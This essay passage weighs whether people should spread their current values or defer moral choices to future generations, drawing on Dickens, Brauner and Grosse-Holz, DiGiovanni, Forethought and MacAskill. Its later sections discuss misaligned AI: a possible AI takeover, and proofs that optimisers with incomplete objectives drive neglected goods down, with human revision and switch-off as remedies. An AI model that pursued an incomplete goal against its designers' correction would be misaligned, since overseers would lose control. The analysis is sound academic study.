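Michael Dickens once found the case for spreading values convincing enough to give his whole 2014 donation budget to The Humane League, an animal charity. *On values spreading* (Dickens 2015) explains why he became more sceptical. He believed he had thought about his values more carefully than perhaps 99.9% of people, but that still left about 7 million who had thought about theirs as carefully, and many of them disagreed with him. He concluded that he would probably change his mind about some of his values if he knew more, and that people should spread only values they are highly confident in. He had enough confidence in the view that many animals matter, but not in the view that we should fill the universe with tiny happy beings.

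Dickens's other main objection is that spreading values is often a zero-sum game. If one person promotes a universe of tiny happy beings and another thinks that would be terrible, each spends resources undoing the other's work. Preventing extinction appeals to people with many different values and gives them all more time to find better ones. Dickens makes an exception for producing good arguments, which he thinks is usually useful even if the author is wrong, as long as the audience can evaluate them.

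Dickens also doubts that the effects last. Researchers can try to measure whether a campaign makes people eat less meat, but that doesn't show that people care more about animals, or that their descendants will. He cites Christiano's guess that persuading another 10% of the world to share his values would make the future less than 1% better, and treats it as a reason to discount present changes in values by a factor of ten. This discount would reduce a 1% increase in supporters in Tomasik's figures to 0.1%, and persuasion would lose its advantage over work to prevent extinction. A 10% increase would shrink to 1%, making persuasion 10 times as effective as that work instead of 100 times.

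Dickens's argument is weaker on urgency. He estimated perhaps a 20% chance that civilisation would collapse within a century, and thought a lock-in of bad values that left people alive was much less likely. A commenter replied that if humans kept control of advanced AI, the systems would probably favour particular values or give most of the power to particular groups. Dickens found this plausible and admitted he hadn't thought of it in many hours of considering the subject. If such a lock-in is likely, it may happen before society's values improve on their own, which would make waiting a mistake.

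### Spreading values while morally uncertain

Whether a morally uncertain person can consistently prefer spreading her present values to deferring depends partly on what she spreads. Suppose she campaigns for a verdict, such as "settle space". Let s be the chance that future agents simply adopt this verdict because of her campaign, and suppose that otherwise they judge as they would have anyway. If they adopt it, the result is the same as if she had decided now, so:

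Gain from deferring after the campaign = (1 − s) × gain from deferring without it

The campaign therefore helps her only if deferring would have been a mistake. Suppose a planner is 60% confident in her lean, expects an overlap of 0.5 and has a σ of 10. She gains about 0.9 by deferring, and a campaign with an even chance of success would halve that gain. Another planner with the same σ is 84% confident and expects an overlap of only 0.3. She would lose about 0.9 by deferring, and the same campaign would halve that loss, so only she has a reason to spread her verdict.

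Being unsure of oneself also doesn't require trusting others. If the first planner expected an overlap of 0, she would lose about 1.0 by deferring, and spreading a view she was only 60% confident in would still be an improvement. But she can't consistently treat future agents as good judges when she considers deferring to them and as having no views of their own when she considers persuading them.

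She could instead spread things that would help future agents judge as she would on reflection, such as evidence about insect minds or the habit of asking who bears the burden of a decision. This raises the overlap without pushing for either answer. If the first planner raised it from 0.5 to 0.6, she would gain about another 0.4 by deferring. She can also spread particular values she is nearly sure would survive reflection, such as opposition to cruelty, even if she is unsure whether settlement is good.

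Her methods matter too, because she can learn from the result if she relies on arguments. If an argument repeatedly fails to persuade careful people, that is some evidence that it is wrong. Slogans and compulsory lessons might win more converts, but they could work just as well for a false view, so their success would not be evidence that she ought to have won.

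## How much overlap to expect

A planner with no lean gains from deferring if overlap is even slightly positive, but one who is 60% confident in her lean needs an overlap of at least 0.26. The case for deferring therefore depends on how closely future agents' preferences match our reflected preferences, as well as on whether they point in roughly the same direction. The main argument for optimism supports a similar direction much better than it supports a close match.

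### Why exact opposition is unlikely

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that if future agents care about moral reflection, their preferences should end up closer to parallel with ours than anti-parallel, because they would have more intelligence, evidence and time than we have. If future agents don't care about reflection, or a misaligned AI system has taken over, preferences would probably be orthogonal to ours, because the space of possible preferences is vast and very little of it is exactly opposed to ours. Averaging over both kinds of future gives a positive overlap.

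We can represent an agent's preferences as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each thing an agent could care about. If projects affect all these things independently and to a similar degree, the correlation between two agents' valuations of projects is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If another agent's arrow points in a random direction in n dimensions, its correlation with ours has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. With 100 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the chance of a correlation below −0.3 is about one in a thousand.

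The chance of a correlation above 0.3 is just as small. A vast space makes close agreement as unlikely as close opposition, unless something pulls future preferences towards ours. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned and openly speculative working draft, contains a similar argument about outcomes. Extremely good ways of arranging matter are a tiny fraction of the possible ways, so a random process would almost never find one. The draft also includes the reply that a tiny starting probability is no obstacle if there is good evidence for a particular result. Any particular order of a pack of cards is extremely improbable in advance, but someone who sees the cards dealt can quickly become 90% sure of it. For Brauner and Grosse-Holz, the evidence has to come from what reflection does and from what our descendants inherit from us.

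Present human values offer some encouragement. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most people would, other things being equal, prefer people and animals to be happy, and that far fewer have a general preference for suffering. Societies also ban hurting others but don't ban helping them, which can restrain a cruel minority. If 5% of a society wanted to make some powerless group suffer and 95% objected, fewer than 5% would probably do it, because the law would deter some of them. But the majority would have to object strongly enough to pass the law, and indifferent people might not bother.

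### Drift and starting points

Reflection may not move everyone's preferences in the same direction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that human moral intuitions might depend on where reflection starts, and that preferences might then drift at random. The preferences of digital minds could drift especially far and fast, because the structure of the human brain would no longer limit them.

Random drift moves overlap towards zero but not below it. Suppose descendants begin with full overlap and lose a tenth of what remains every century. Overlap falls to about 0.35 after 1,000 years and to less than 0.01 after 5,000. The planner who needs overlap of 0.26 could defer to people living up to twelve centuries from now, but not to anyone later. A planner with no lean would still gain very little from deferring to those later people, but the gain would be above zero.

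Unlike drift, dependence on starting points makes a civilisation's final preferences partly predictable from its early conditions. *Should we expect moral convergence?* suggests that our final preferences may depend heavily on higher intelligence having developed in monkeys and not in bees, lobsters or tigers. If so, we should agree more with our descendants than with aliens, because our descendants start from nearly the same place as we do.

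But a shared starting point may matter less as reflection goes on. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. People today have done very little moral reflection, so their agreement may only show that their views haven't had time to diverge. Future people may also change themselves in different ways, with some staying human and others uploading and redesigning their minds, and they may consult AI advisers trained on different principles. This complicates the optimistic argument, because the extra time for thought that should make future agents wiser also gives small differences more time to grow.

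### Independent aims that clash

Overlap on a decision depends on the available options as well as on values. For example, conservationists and people concerned about wild animals can clash over habitat destruction even though their aims are orthogonal. Suppose that projects which create more wilderness usually create more suffering too, so that the correlation between a project's value for conservation and its value for animals is −0.6. A planner who cares only about the animals then has an overlap of −0.6 with conservationist successors, and the better they understand ecology, the more reliably they will choose what she opposes. If the successors later learn to give wild animals good lives without altering habitats, the correlation could rise to zero or above without any change in values.

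There are so many possible preferences that successors who want insects to suffer are unlikely, but this gives little protection against successors who care about something else. A decision about settling planets may depend on a single trade-off, and those successors can easily decide it differently than we would.

Institutions can similarly produce outcomes that don't match people's values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that today's economic and political systems often produce results that few people want and that give too much weight to the interests of the powerful. They expect future agents to have better tools for settling disagreements. If they are wrong, future actions could be orthogonal to our reflected preferences even though future preferences are not.

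### Selection and shared biases

Evolution, unlike drift, isn't random, and it could remove concern for others. In small tribes of relatives, people who helped others because it felt good had an advantage. But agents who plan well can cooperate exactly when it benefits them, so helping for its own sake may become a handicap.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer with Christiano's argument that selection will favour patience over selfishness. Agents who want a good distant future have good reason to survive, gather resources and unite against selfish rivals. Carl Shulman adds that in a race to settle space, such agents would be only slightly worse off than those who cared only about expansion. Tomasik accepts that altruism might survive, but warns against relying on theory here. Humane values have only mild control over the world today, so he would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.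 Forethought points out that patient agents may also pursue the wrong goals, such as their own interests or a misguided ideology.

Anthony DiGiovanni raises the more troubling objection that selection and shared biases may push every surviving civilisation in the same wrong direction. A species whose members all thought suffering outweighed the good in life would probably not last, and neither would a culture that discouraged having children. Whoever settles space will probably descend from people who felt existence was worth the suffering, whether or not they were right.

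He thinks other biases work in the same direction. People often accept suffering that prevents more suffering later, such as a painful operation, and may wrongly conclude that pleasure itself can make up for agony. They may also resist a gloomy view because it is unwelcome, or undervalue a world of quiet contentment because it sounds dull. If reflection leaves these biases in place, civilisations could agree because they share the same biases, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Should we expect moral convergence?* describes a related danger, "power convergence", in which civilisations come to share aims that help wealth, technology or population grow but have little to do with what is good.

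This objection is weaker than it appears. Explaining why a belief spreads doesn't show that it is false, and biases may also distort suffering-focused views, for instance if people can't grasp how much good a huge number of happy lives would contain. Also, if a planner's own reflection would lead her to think that existence is worth its suffering, successors who think so agree with her. The objection applies to a planner who expects her own reflection to remove a bias that theirs would keep. She shares their evolutionary history, so she needs a reason to think she is different. One possible reason is that selection acts on populations, so a few individuals can reason their way to a view that discourages reproduction, but a civilisation in which that view prevailed might not last.

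### Forty to one or ten to one

DiGiovanni also disputes a number. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate whether humanity would relieve more disvalue in space than it would create, from the standpoint of someone who gives no weight to creating new value. They describe the inputs as wild guesses:

- There is a 20% chance that, with more insight, we would find the universe already full of beings or things we care about.
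- If it is, future agents will use 25% of their altruistic resources to reduce the disvalue that already exists.
- They will devote 40 times as many resources to aims parallel to our reflected preferences as to anti-parallel ones.
- A unit of resources can relieve as much disvalue as it can create.

For each unit that goes into creating disvalue, 40 units go into altruistic aims. On average, 20% × 25% = 5% of those 40 units relieve existing disvalue, which makes 2 units. Humanity therefore relieves twice as much as it creates. In general:

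Disvalue relieved ÷ disvalue created = 0.05 × (parallel resources ÷ anti-parallel resources)

The two sides balance at a ratio of 20. (Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat the anti-parallel share as 1/40 of the combined total instead of 1/41, which moves the balance point to 21.) DiGiovanni accepts their other figures but thinks the ratio should be at most 10. At 10, humanity would relieve only half as much disvalue as it created. He still counts the chance of such rescues in favour of survival, but doesn't think it outweighs the harm.

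The disagreement is partly about what belongs on each side of the ratio. Brauner and Grosse-Holz classify resources by what agents are trying to achieve. DiGiovanni worries that well-intentioned projects could also increase extreme suffering, for example by helping extraterrestrials to multiply. Suppose altruistically motivated resources outnumber cruelly motivated ones 40 to 1, but some of the altruistic resources backfire and do as much harm per unit as deliberate cruelty. If about 2.4% backfire, the effective ratio drops to 20 to 1, and if about 7% do, it drops to 10 to 1. Someone could therefore accept that cruel people will be very rare and still agree with DiGiovanni.

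The other guesses matter just as much. If the chance of finding a universe full of things we care about is 10% instead of 20%, the ratio must be 40 to break even, while at 40% a ratio of 10 is enough. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also call their result an upper bound, because there might not be enough disvalue within reach to use up a quarter of the altruistic resources.

The ratio leaves out resources that serve orthogonal aims, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept may be most of the total. Suppose these are ten times the parallel and anti-parallel resources combined. Then for each unit used for cruelty, 410 units go to things we are indifferent to. If each of those units caused, as a side effect, even 0.25% as much harm as a unit of deliberate cruelty, the net benefit at a ratio of 40 would disappear.

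For the same reason, we can infer little from the ratio about how much overlap to expect. The ratio could be 40 to 1 whether future agents put 90% of their resources into aims we share or only 1%.

### If there are moral truths

Moral realism, the view that some moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, offers the simplest reason to expect high overlap. Future agents might discover those truths, and so might we on reflection. *Should we expect moral convergence?* allows that rational agents might reach the same moral views from any starting point if moral truth attracts them as strongly as mathematical truth does. The view it presents as most appealing, though almost certainly mistaken, is that some experiences show anyone who has them that they are good. People who wanted to do right and tried many kinds of experience would then come to agree, but they might still miss most of the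 possible value if they never discovered the best experiences.

Misaligned AI systems and aliens would also converge on a truth this compelling, provided they could reason generally. That would make deferring safer, but it would also remove much of the reason to prefer human descendants to other successors.

Forethought asks a more demanding question: whether most people with power will reach the correct moral view and also be motivated to act on it. They would need to want whatever turns out to be best, not just the particular things they think are best. Moral realism makes shared beliefs more likely, but it may make the motivation to act on them less likely, because the correct view could seem weird or even alien to people.

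People could lack the motivation to act morally for different reasons, depending on how moral beliefs affect motivation. Internalist philosophers think that believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people may avoid learning truths that would commit them to sacrifices, much as some people dislike being lectured about giving to charity. Externalists think a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. If so, a whole society could agree on what is right without changing its behavior. Either way, successors could have access to an excellent moral theory and still settle space for profit.

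### If there are none

Anti-realists deny that there are such mind-independent truths. On the simplest subjectivist view, one outcome is morally better than another for you if you prefer it. More sophisticated views appeal to what an idealised version of you would prefer, which is close to the standard of reflected preferences. Agreement then depends on whether people who reflect in different ways would reach the same preferences.

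Forethought doubts that people who reflect on their values will come to agree, because they have to make many choices that logic and evidence don't settle. They have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions, how much they value a simple theory, and how far to let reflection change them. Even two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, might disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind to create.

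It is hard to reply that there is one correct way to reflect, because an objective standard of correct reflection looks much like the moral facts that anti-realists set out to avoid. Philosophers remain divided on whether fully rational people would come to want the same things. According to notes in *Should we expect moral convergence?*, Michael Smith thinks we can have some confidence that they would, while David Sobel doubts it and still defends a subjectivist view based on idealised preferences.

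Forethought's argument concerns near-complete agreement, because Forethought believes only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Deferring a single decision may require much less agreement. For example, two people who disagree about the best possible experience can both refuse to fill a planet with miserable insects. Anti-realism is therefore a good reason to expect incomplete overlap but a much weaker reason to expect none.

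A planner who is unsure about all this can average over the possibilities, provided the stakes are similar in each. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that moral truths exist and that she would accept them on reflection. If both are true, she expects an overlap of 0.5, because future agents have an even chance of accepting and acting on those truths and otherwise share none of her reflected preferences. If not, she expects an overlap of 0.2, from shared human origins. Her overall estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. That is enough to justify deferring if she is 60% confident in her lean, but not if she is 69% confident, which requires 0.44. If she expected no overlap in the second case, her estimate would be 0.2, which is too low at either level of confidence.

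### Present agreement and past progress

People with very different moral outlooks already agree on a lot. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and many apparent moral disputes are really about facts. Forethought thinks this agreement will weaken as technology improves. Health and wealth are useful for almost any aim, but once people have plenty of both, they will turn to what they value for its own sake. Someone who values pleasure might then design a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which would look poor to someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying desires.

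Some agreement also comes from pressure. After years of pressure from the US government, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their change of mind may be sincere, but it is poor evidence that independent reflection leads people to the same view.

Past moral progress raises a similar problem. Each generation judges history by values it inherited from that history, so the past tends to look like a path towards the truth. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread through historical luck, because they suited industrial economies, or because trade rewarded conformity. None of these causes would guarantee further progress, and an economy that no longer needed human labour might remove some of them. Many past victories also depended on mistreated people campaigning for themselves,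 but animals such as chickens can't do that, and designers could build digital minds that never complain.

Better advice and greater wealth could increase the overlap. AI advisers might correct factual mistakes and faulty reasoning, but many people may not want to follow reflection wherever it leads. Forethought gives the example of someone who might buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after countless years of ethical thought, they would no longer see any reason to favour their partner over a stranger.

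The argument from wealth is that people who have satisfied their selfish wants will spend more of their remaining money on others. Billionaires' giving so far doesn't support this much. Forethought estimates that they hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of that income.

### How people expect their values to change

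In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as success and security. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, while the others predicted how they would answer ten years later. At every age the researchers could analyse, people predicted less change over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered over the previous ten. The gap narrowed with age but persisted among people over fifty.

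In a smaller study of 170 people, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago in the coming week. Someone who commits future resources to her present values may likewise be committing too much.

However, people might remember more change than actually occurred. In *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, written for the British Psychological Society, Jarrett (2013) objected that data on actual change would be more convincing. Quoidbach and colleagues partly checked this, for personality only, using a separate American survey that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where 1 means no change, the two sets of results scored 0.52. Remembered change in the researchers' own sample gave almost the same figure, 0.51, while predicted change gave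 0.65. People seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little.

This may not carry over to values. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* also found that people underestimated how much personality changes, compared with studies that followed people over time, but they made this mistake much less often about matters of self and identity. Culture may matter too. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their basic values to change less than they remembered them changing, while Chinese participants expected and remembered similar amounts of change. Most participants in the 2013 values study were women, and all came through the website of a French television programme.

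If the finding does hold for values, it suggests that people should be less sure their present views will last, which strengthens the case for keeping decisions open. But it measures how much views change, not whether they improve. Descendants who change more than we expect might move towards the preferences we would have on reflection, or away from them.

### Whether countries are growing more alike

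Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed the answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They took 40 questions about values that appeared in every round, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and measured the spread of the national averages.

The spread between countries increased for 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. The result also held among 33 countries that supplied data in each of three decades, so it doesn't just reflect new countries joining the survey.

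On average, though, the spread rose by only about 0.004 per round. On the seven questions with the most divergence, the increase had levelled off by the later rounds. Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries were becoming more alike.

Countries can grow further apart while moving in the same direction. *Cultures and Persons* reports that values emphasising individual freedom rose in almost all the nations sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. If one country moves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale of these values while another moves from 0.3 to 0.4, the gap between them triples, although both have become more liberal. The slower country might catch up later. Different speeds can't fully explain the widening gaps, though, because Pakistan increasingly emphasised obedience.

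The survey makes it harder to argue that trade and shared technology will make human values converge on their own. It is much weaker evidence about how much preferences about settling space will overlap, because people who disagree about divorce can still agree about whether to create suffering animals.

### Ordinary change and idealised reflection

People answered these surveys without the learning and extra thought that idealised reflection involves. A person's values may change over ten years because of a good argument, but also because of a new job, having children or getting older. Wealth, religion and politics may all contribute to changes in a country's values. Values could therefore diverge even if the respondents would agree after reflection, or converge only because people were copying each other.

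Structured deliberation would be a closer test. Researchers could recruit people with opposed moral views, give them accurate information and the best arguments on each side, and record their values before and after discussion. Some groups could deliberate separately, so that pressure within one group couldn't explain agreement between groups. Researchers could follow up months later to check whether the changes lasted and whether participants still endorsed them.

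Even then, participants who grew closer might only have learned the same facts, which would show that they had shared values all along, and those who stayed apart might have needed more time. An experiment like this might last a few days and would leave everyone with an ordinary human mind, and some people would want far more than that before trusting their own reflection.

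## Whether partly shared values bring a proportionate share of the value

Suppose that on reflection we would want the inhabitants of a settled galaxy to be happy, free, and different from one another. Our successors pursue happiness and freedom but give no thought to variety, so they fill the galaxy with happy, free clones. This outcome scores 1 out of 1 for happiness, 1 out of 1 for freedom, and 0 for variety. If the value of the whole is the sum of the scores, our successors secure 2 out of a possible 3, or two thirds, but if it is the product, they secure nothing, because 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

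Both answers depend on further assumptions. The sum is two thirds only if each good has its own limit. If successors could turn the resources they save by neglecting variety into extra happiness, with no loss of value per unit, we would lose nothing. The product is zero only if neglect leaves no variety, and it would be 0.5 if variety survived by accident at half its best level.

It also matters a great deal whether successors undervalue a good or ignore it. Suppose value is the product of the amounts of the three goods, and each amount is proportional to the resources spent on it, so that an equal split is best. Successors who spend only a tenth of their resources on variety, and divide the rest equally between the other two goods, still secure about 55% of the best possible value, but they secure none if they spend nothing on variety.

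How much value we would get from 60% overlap depends on how the goods we value combine and how the overlap is distributed among them. With five goods, successors who reach 60% of the best level on each secure 60% of the value if it is a sum, but about 8% if it is a product. Successors who reach the best level on three goods and achieve nothing on the other two also secure 60% of the sum, but none of the product.

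### Whether one missing value ruins the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2009 that human value is fragile in this way. He imagined a mind that has almost all our values but doesn't get bored. It would find the best single experience it could and replay it for as long as the universe allowed. Another mind might want the feeling of making discoveries and finding love, without caring whether it had discovered anything or had anyone to love. Yudkowsky thought such futures would contain almost nothing of worth, despite the values those minds shared with us. He claimed that there is more than one value whose loss would have this effect, but not that losing any value would.

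In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the discussion beneath Yudkowsky's essay, he compares expecting a good future without human values to expecting a randomly chosen lottery ticket to win. The economist Robin Hanson, who had read the whole series and still disagreed, asked whether, if so, the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that we judge evolution's path by the values it gave us, so of course the path looks fortunate.

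The lottery comparison fits successors who inherit nothing from us. Successors who inherit most of our values are more like the mind without boredom, and for them the argument works only if some values are critical. One commenter points out that listing the values likely to survive doesn't help if a critical one is missing, but adds that we may not have any critical values. Yudkowsky's evidence is our reaction to his examples, which varies from person to person. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters, for example, could regard an endlessly repeated ecstasy as close to ideal.

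Another commenter agrees that relentless pursuit of a slightly wrong aim would probably make the universe dull, but thinks this requires one agent with an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. The loss does depend on what successors have the power to do. If they only choose between projects designed by others, and the projects vary independently and evenly on happiness, freedom and variety, then the valuations of successors who ignore variety have a correlation with ours of about 0.82 if value is a sum and 0.75 if it is a product. The two correlations are close because variety is left to chance, so many projects have some anyway. Successors who can redesign the galaxy will have reason to take resources away from variety and use them for happiness and freedom.

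### Optimisers that neglect part of what we want

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this kind of neglect is disastrous. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot has an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and it keeps raising its score until it is as close to the maximum as possible. If the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because the robot could otherwise sacrifice a little more of it to gain something the objective does mention.

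That might be tolerable if the lowest level were not too bad. Their main theorem concerns cases where it isn't. Its central assumption is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. If this holds, a robot with any incomplete objective will eventually push the human's utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided some neglected attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the compactness assumption fails, some incomplete objective can avoid this result.

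The theorem can also apply when value is a sum rather than a product. Suppose our successors want output, X, and ignore the welfare of their digital workers, Y. By our standards the value is X + Y, and both start at 0. Producing X units of output takes X² units of resources, and each unit of welfare taken from the workers frees one unit of resources. Taking a quarter of a unit of welfare frees enough resources for half a unit of output, so the total rises to 0.25. Taking one unit allows one unit of output, and the total is back at 0. Taking 100 units allows only 10, and the total is −90. The successors share one of our two aims, and their efforts help at first. But each additional unit of output takes more resources than the last, and the successors have no reason to stop because they don't value the workers' welfare.

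Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of the four can total at most 100, so the best possible sum is 20, with 5 of each. If the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, with equal weight on each, it ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1, or 71% of the best. That may be worse than the state the system started from, but the loss is limited because pushing diversity or wellbeing below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

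How far a neglected good can fall matters as much as whether we add or multiply the values of different goods. If the value of variety can't fall below zero, successors who ignore variety can still achieve much of the total when we add. But if they ignore the welfare of powerless beings, and those beings take fewer resources to run when miserable, the total can become very negative even when we add.

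### Remedies and the limits of ability

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two kinds of restriction can make an incomplete objective useful. One is to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any improvement in the robot's score is a real improvement. In the example of the workers, successors could then produce more only by finding methods that left welfare unchanged. This is difficult because someone has to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

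The other restriction is to let the human revise the objective as the world changes. If the robot could waste resources freely, the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. An efficient robot, however, sacrifices an attribute only to gain something it is pursuing. The human can then give it the attributes on which an extra unit of resources currently does the most good, and small changes will be improvements. As these attributes improve, further spending on them does less good, so the human has to update the list. In the workers' case, the update is needed when output reaches 0.5, where another unit of resources is worth as much spent on welfare as on output. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the human to react. Combining the two restrictions can lead to the best outcome, under additional assumptions about the shape of utility and costs.

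We can't keep revising our successors' aims after we die. This is a weak reason to decide now, because a decision that bound the future would itself be a fixed objective, written by people who may have left something out. Successors who keep noticing what they have neglected could do some of the revising themselves. So the theorem counts against giving a powerful agent a permanent and incomplete aim, whoever chooses it. It counts against deferring only if successors are more likely than we are to fix their aims too early, or less likely to notice what those aims omit.

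A newer result suggests that greater ability can make a wrong goal more dangerous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an untrained humanoid robot with random controls, which falls over and does little harm, with a superintelligent robot given a random goal, which might rearrange the whole world to achieve it. They prove that, under their assumptions, a capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes does unacceptably badly unless the goal contains a great deal of information about what its designer wants. The minimum amount of information is the product of two quantities. The first grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The second grows as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be attainable, because a list of good outcomes is of little use if most of them turn out to be impossible.

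Suppose an acceptable result is worth 0.5 and an arbitrary goal would yield about 0.01. The rarity factor is then 2.3 bits. If no outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the goal needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Descendants inherit far more information than that from their culture, though not all of it concerns values. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic requirements to be vastly larger. But their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The version that relaxes this assumption allows generalisation only within groups of similar outcomes. People who learn that one kind of animal can suffer often change their minds about other kinds too.

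Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent with even a little information about its designer's wishes can do better than an uninformed one, if its capability is suitably limited. This complicates the earlier argument that successors who give X only a third of their resources could make up for it by being more than three times as effective. If the successors' aims omit something important and nobody can revise them, extra ability may make the successors harmful to us rather than helpful.

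### How narrow the target is

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much of the best achievable value ordinary good futures would secure. They call a future "mostly-great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, on a scale where extinction is worth 0. They measure value by gambles, so a future falls short of half if we should give up the certainty of getting it for a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. A wide range of futures are mostly-great on an "easygoing" moral view, but few are on a "fussy" one, perhaps fewer than 1% of those that might occur if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes.

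"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, with hardly any suffering among animals or digital beings. Most of us would be delighted with it. But if more happy lives are better, this society might achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value, even with everyone in it content, because it leaves nearly all the stars unused. If it went on to create a great many digital beings who enjoyed serving others, it would be wonderful on some views and monstrous on views that condemn owning any being with moral status.

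Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future in the top 0.1% scores about 0.48, while one that only just makes the top quarter scores 0.034, or about 7% as much. If value were the average of the same five factors, the second future would have about 68% of the value of the first. The model assumes rather than shows that value works like a product. Successors with good values would also do much better than chance on each factor. If they reached 0.9 on all five, the product would be 0.59.

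A view can also be fussy without treating value as a product of several factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe linear views, on which each parcel of resources contributes independently to total value. On such a view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the value possible in the reachable universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best use of each parcel to be far better than almost any other, just as the best experiences seem far better than ordinary ones. If they are right, successors who settled the whole reachable universe but pursued a slightly wrong kind of happiness might achieve very little of the possible value.

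Linear views still allow partial success, because what happens to one parcel of resources doesn't reduce the value of another. If 10% of the future's resources went to exactly what we would want on reflection and the rest went to things we consider neutral, we would get 10% of the best feasible value. This is far from mostly great by the definition above, but it is still 2 billion galaxies' worth. For someone deciding whether to defer, the relevant comparison is with what would happen otherwise. On a linear view, going from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value is worth exactly as much as going from 45% to 55%.

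On some views, even less overlap is enough. Suppose value has an upper limit, and x star systems filled with what we want give us x/(1 + x) of that limit. One system gives us half of it, and 10,000 systems give us 99.99%. Successors who settled a million systems and gave 1% of them to our aims would then secure nearly all the possible value. But this depends on how we combine good and bad. Suppose ten other systems are full of misery, and a system of misery is as bad as a system of happiness is good. If we subtract the bad systems from the good ones before applying the formula, they hardly matter. If we apply the formula to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, the total falls from 0.9999 to about 0.09.

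Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to treat goods and bads separately, so they think most limited views are fussy too, because on those views a mostly-great future must contain almost nothing bad. They consider easygoing views possible but not very plausible. For example, if bads are subtracted from goods first, adding one happy star system to a million happy galaxies and a million miserable ones could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

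A planner who can't decide between these views might average them, but the result depends on how she puts them on one scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with equal confidence in three views. One unlimited view values the common-sense utopia at 0.0001 of the best feasible future, and two limited views each value it at 0.8. If all three agree on the size of the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, the average is about 0.53. On the methods of comparison they find more plausible, that gap is larger on the unlimited view, so the average falls. Relative to the best feasible future, partial overlap then looks less valuable than a simple average suggests.

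### Complex value and simple disvalue

DiGiovanni doubts that partly aligned successors who missed the best outcomes would also avoid the worst. Many people who care about the long-term future think that good lives need a combination of things, such as pleasure, real relationships and variety, whereas intense pain is very bad on its own. If he is right, successors who lack one part of our values may lose most of the good while still producing the bad, which would make a steep loss harder to accept.

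Suppose settling a galaxy produces 100 units of value if our successors share every component of our values, and causes 10 units of suffering whatever they value. If value is the sum of three equal components, successors who share two of them produce a net value of about 67 − 10 = 57. If value is the product of the components, a missing component reduces the value to zero, and the net value is −10. Settlement is then good on average only if the chance that successors share all the components is above 10%. A more suffering-focused view might count the same suffering as 40 units, and the chance would then have to be above 40%.

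This makes settlement look worse, but successors wouldn't necessarily decide badly about it. They could refuse to settle without sharing our whole idea of a good life, as long as they gave enough weight to suffering and were realistic about what they could achieve. They might wrongly choose to settle if they overlooked variety and thought their clones made the suffering worthwhile. Successors who cared about variety but not about pain would be more dangerous, even if they shared as many components of our values.

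Simpler values may also be more likely to be shared. One participant in *What is human morals and metamorals?* gives an evolved alien species a high chance of having something like pleasure and pain, a medium chance of sharing our kind of boredom, and a low chance of having a sense of humour. If something similar holds for our descendants, an aversion to pain is among the last things they will lose. But they might care only about their own pain, as people mostly have in their treatment of farmed animals.

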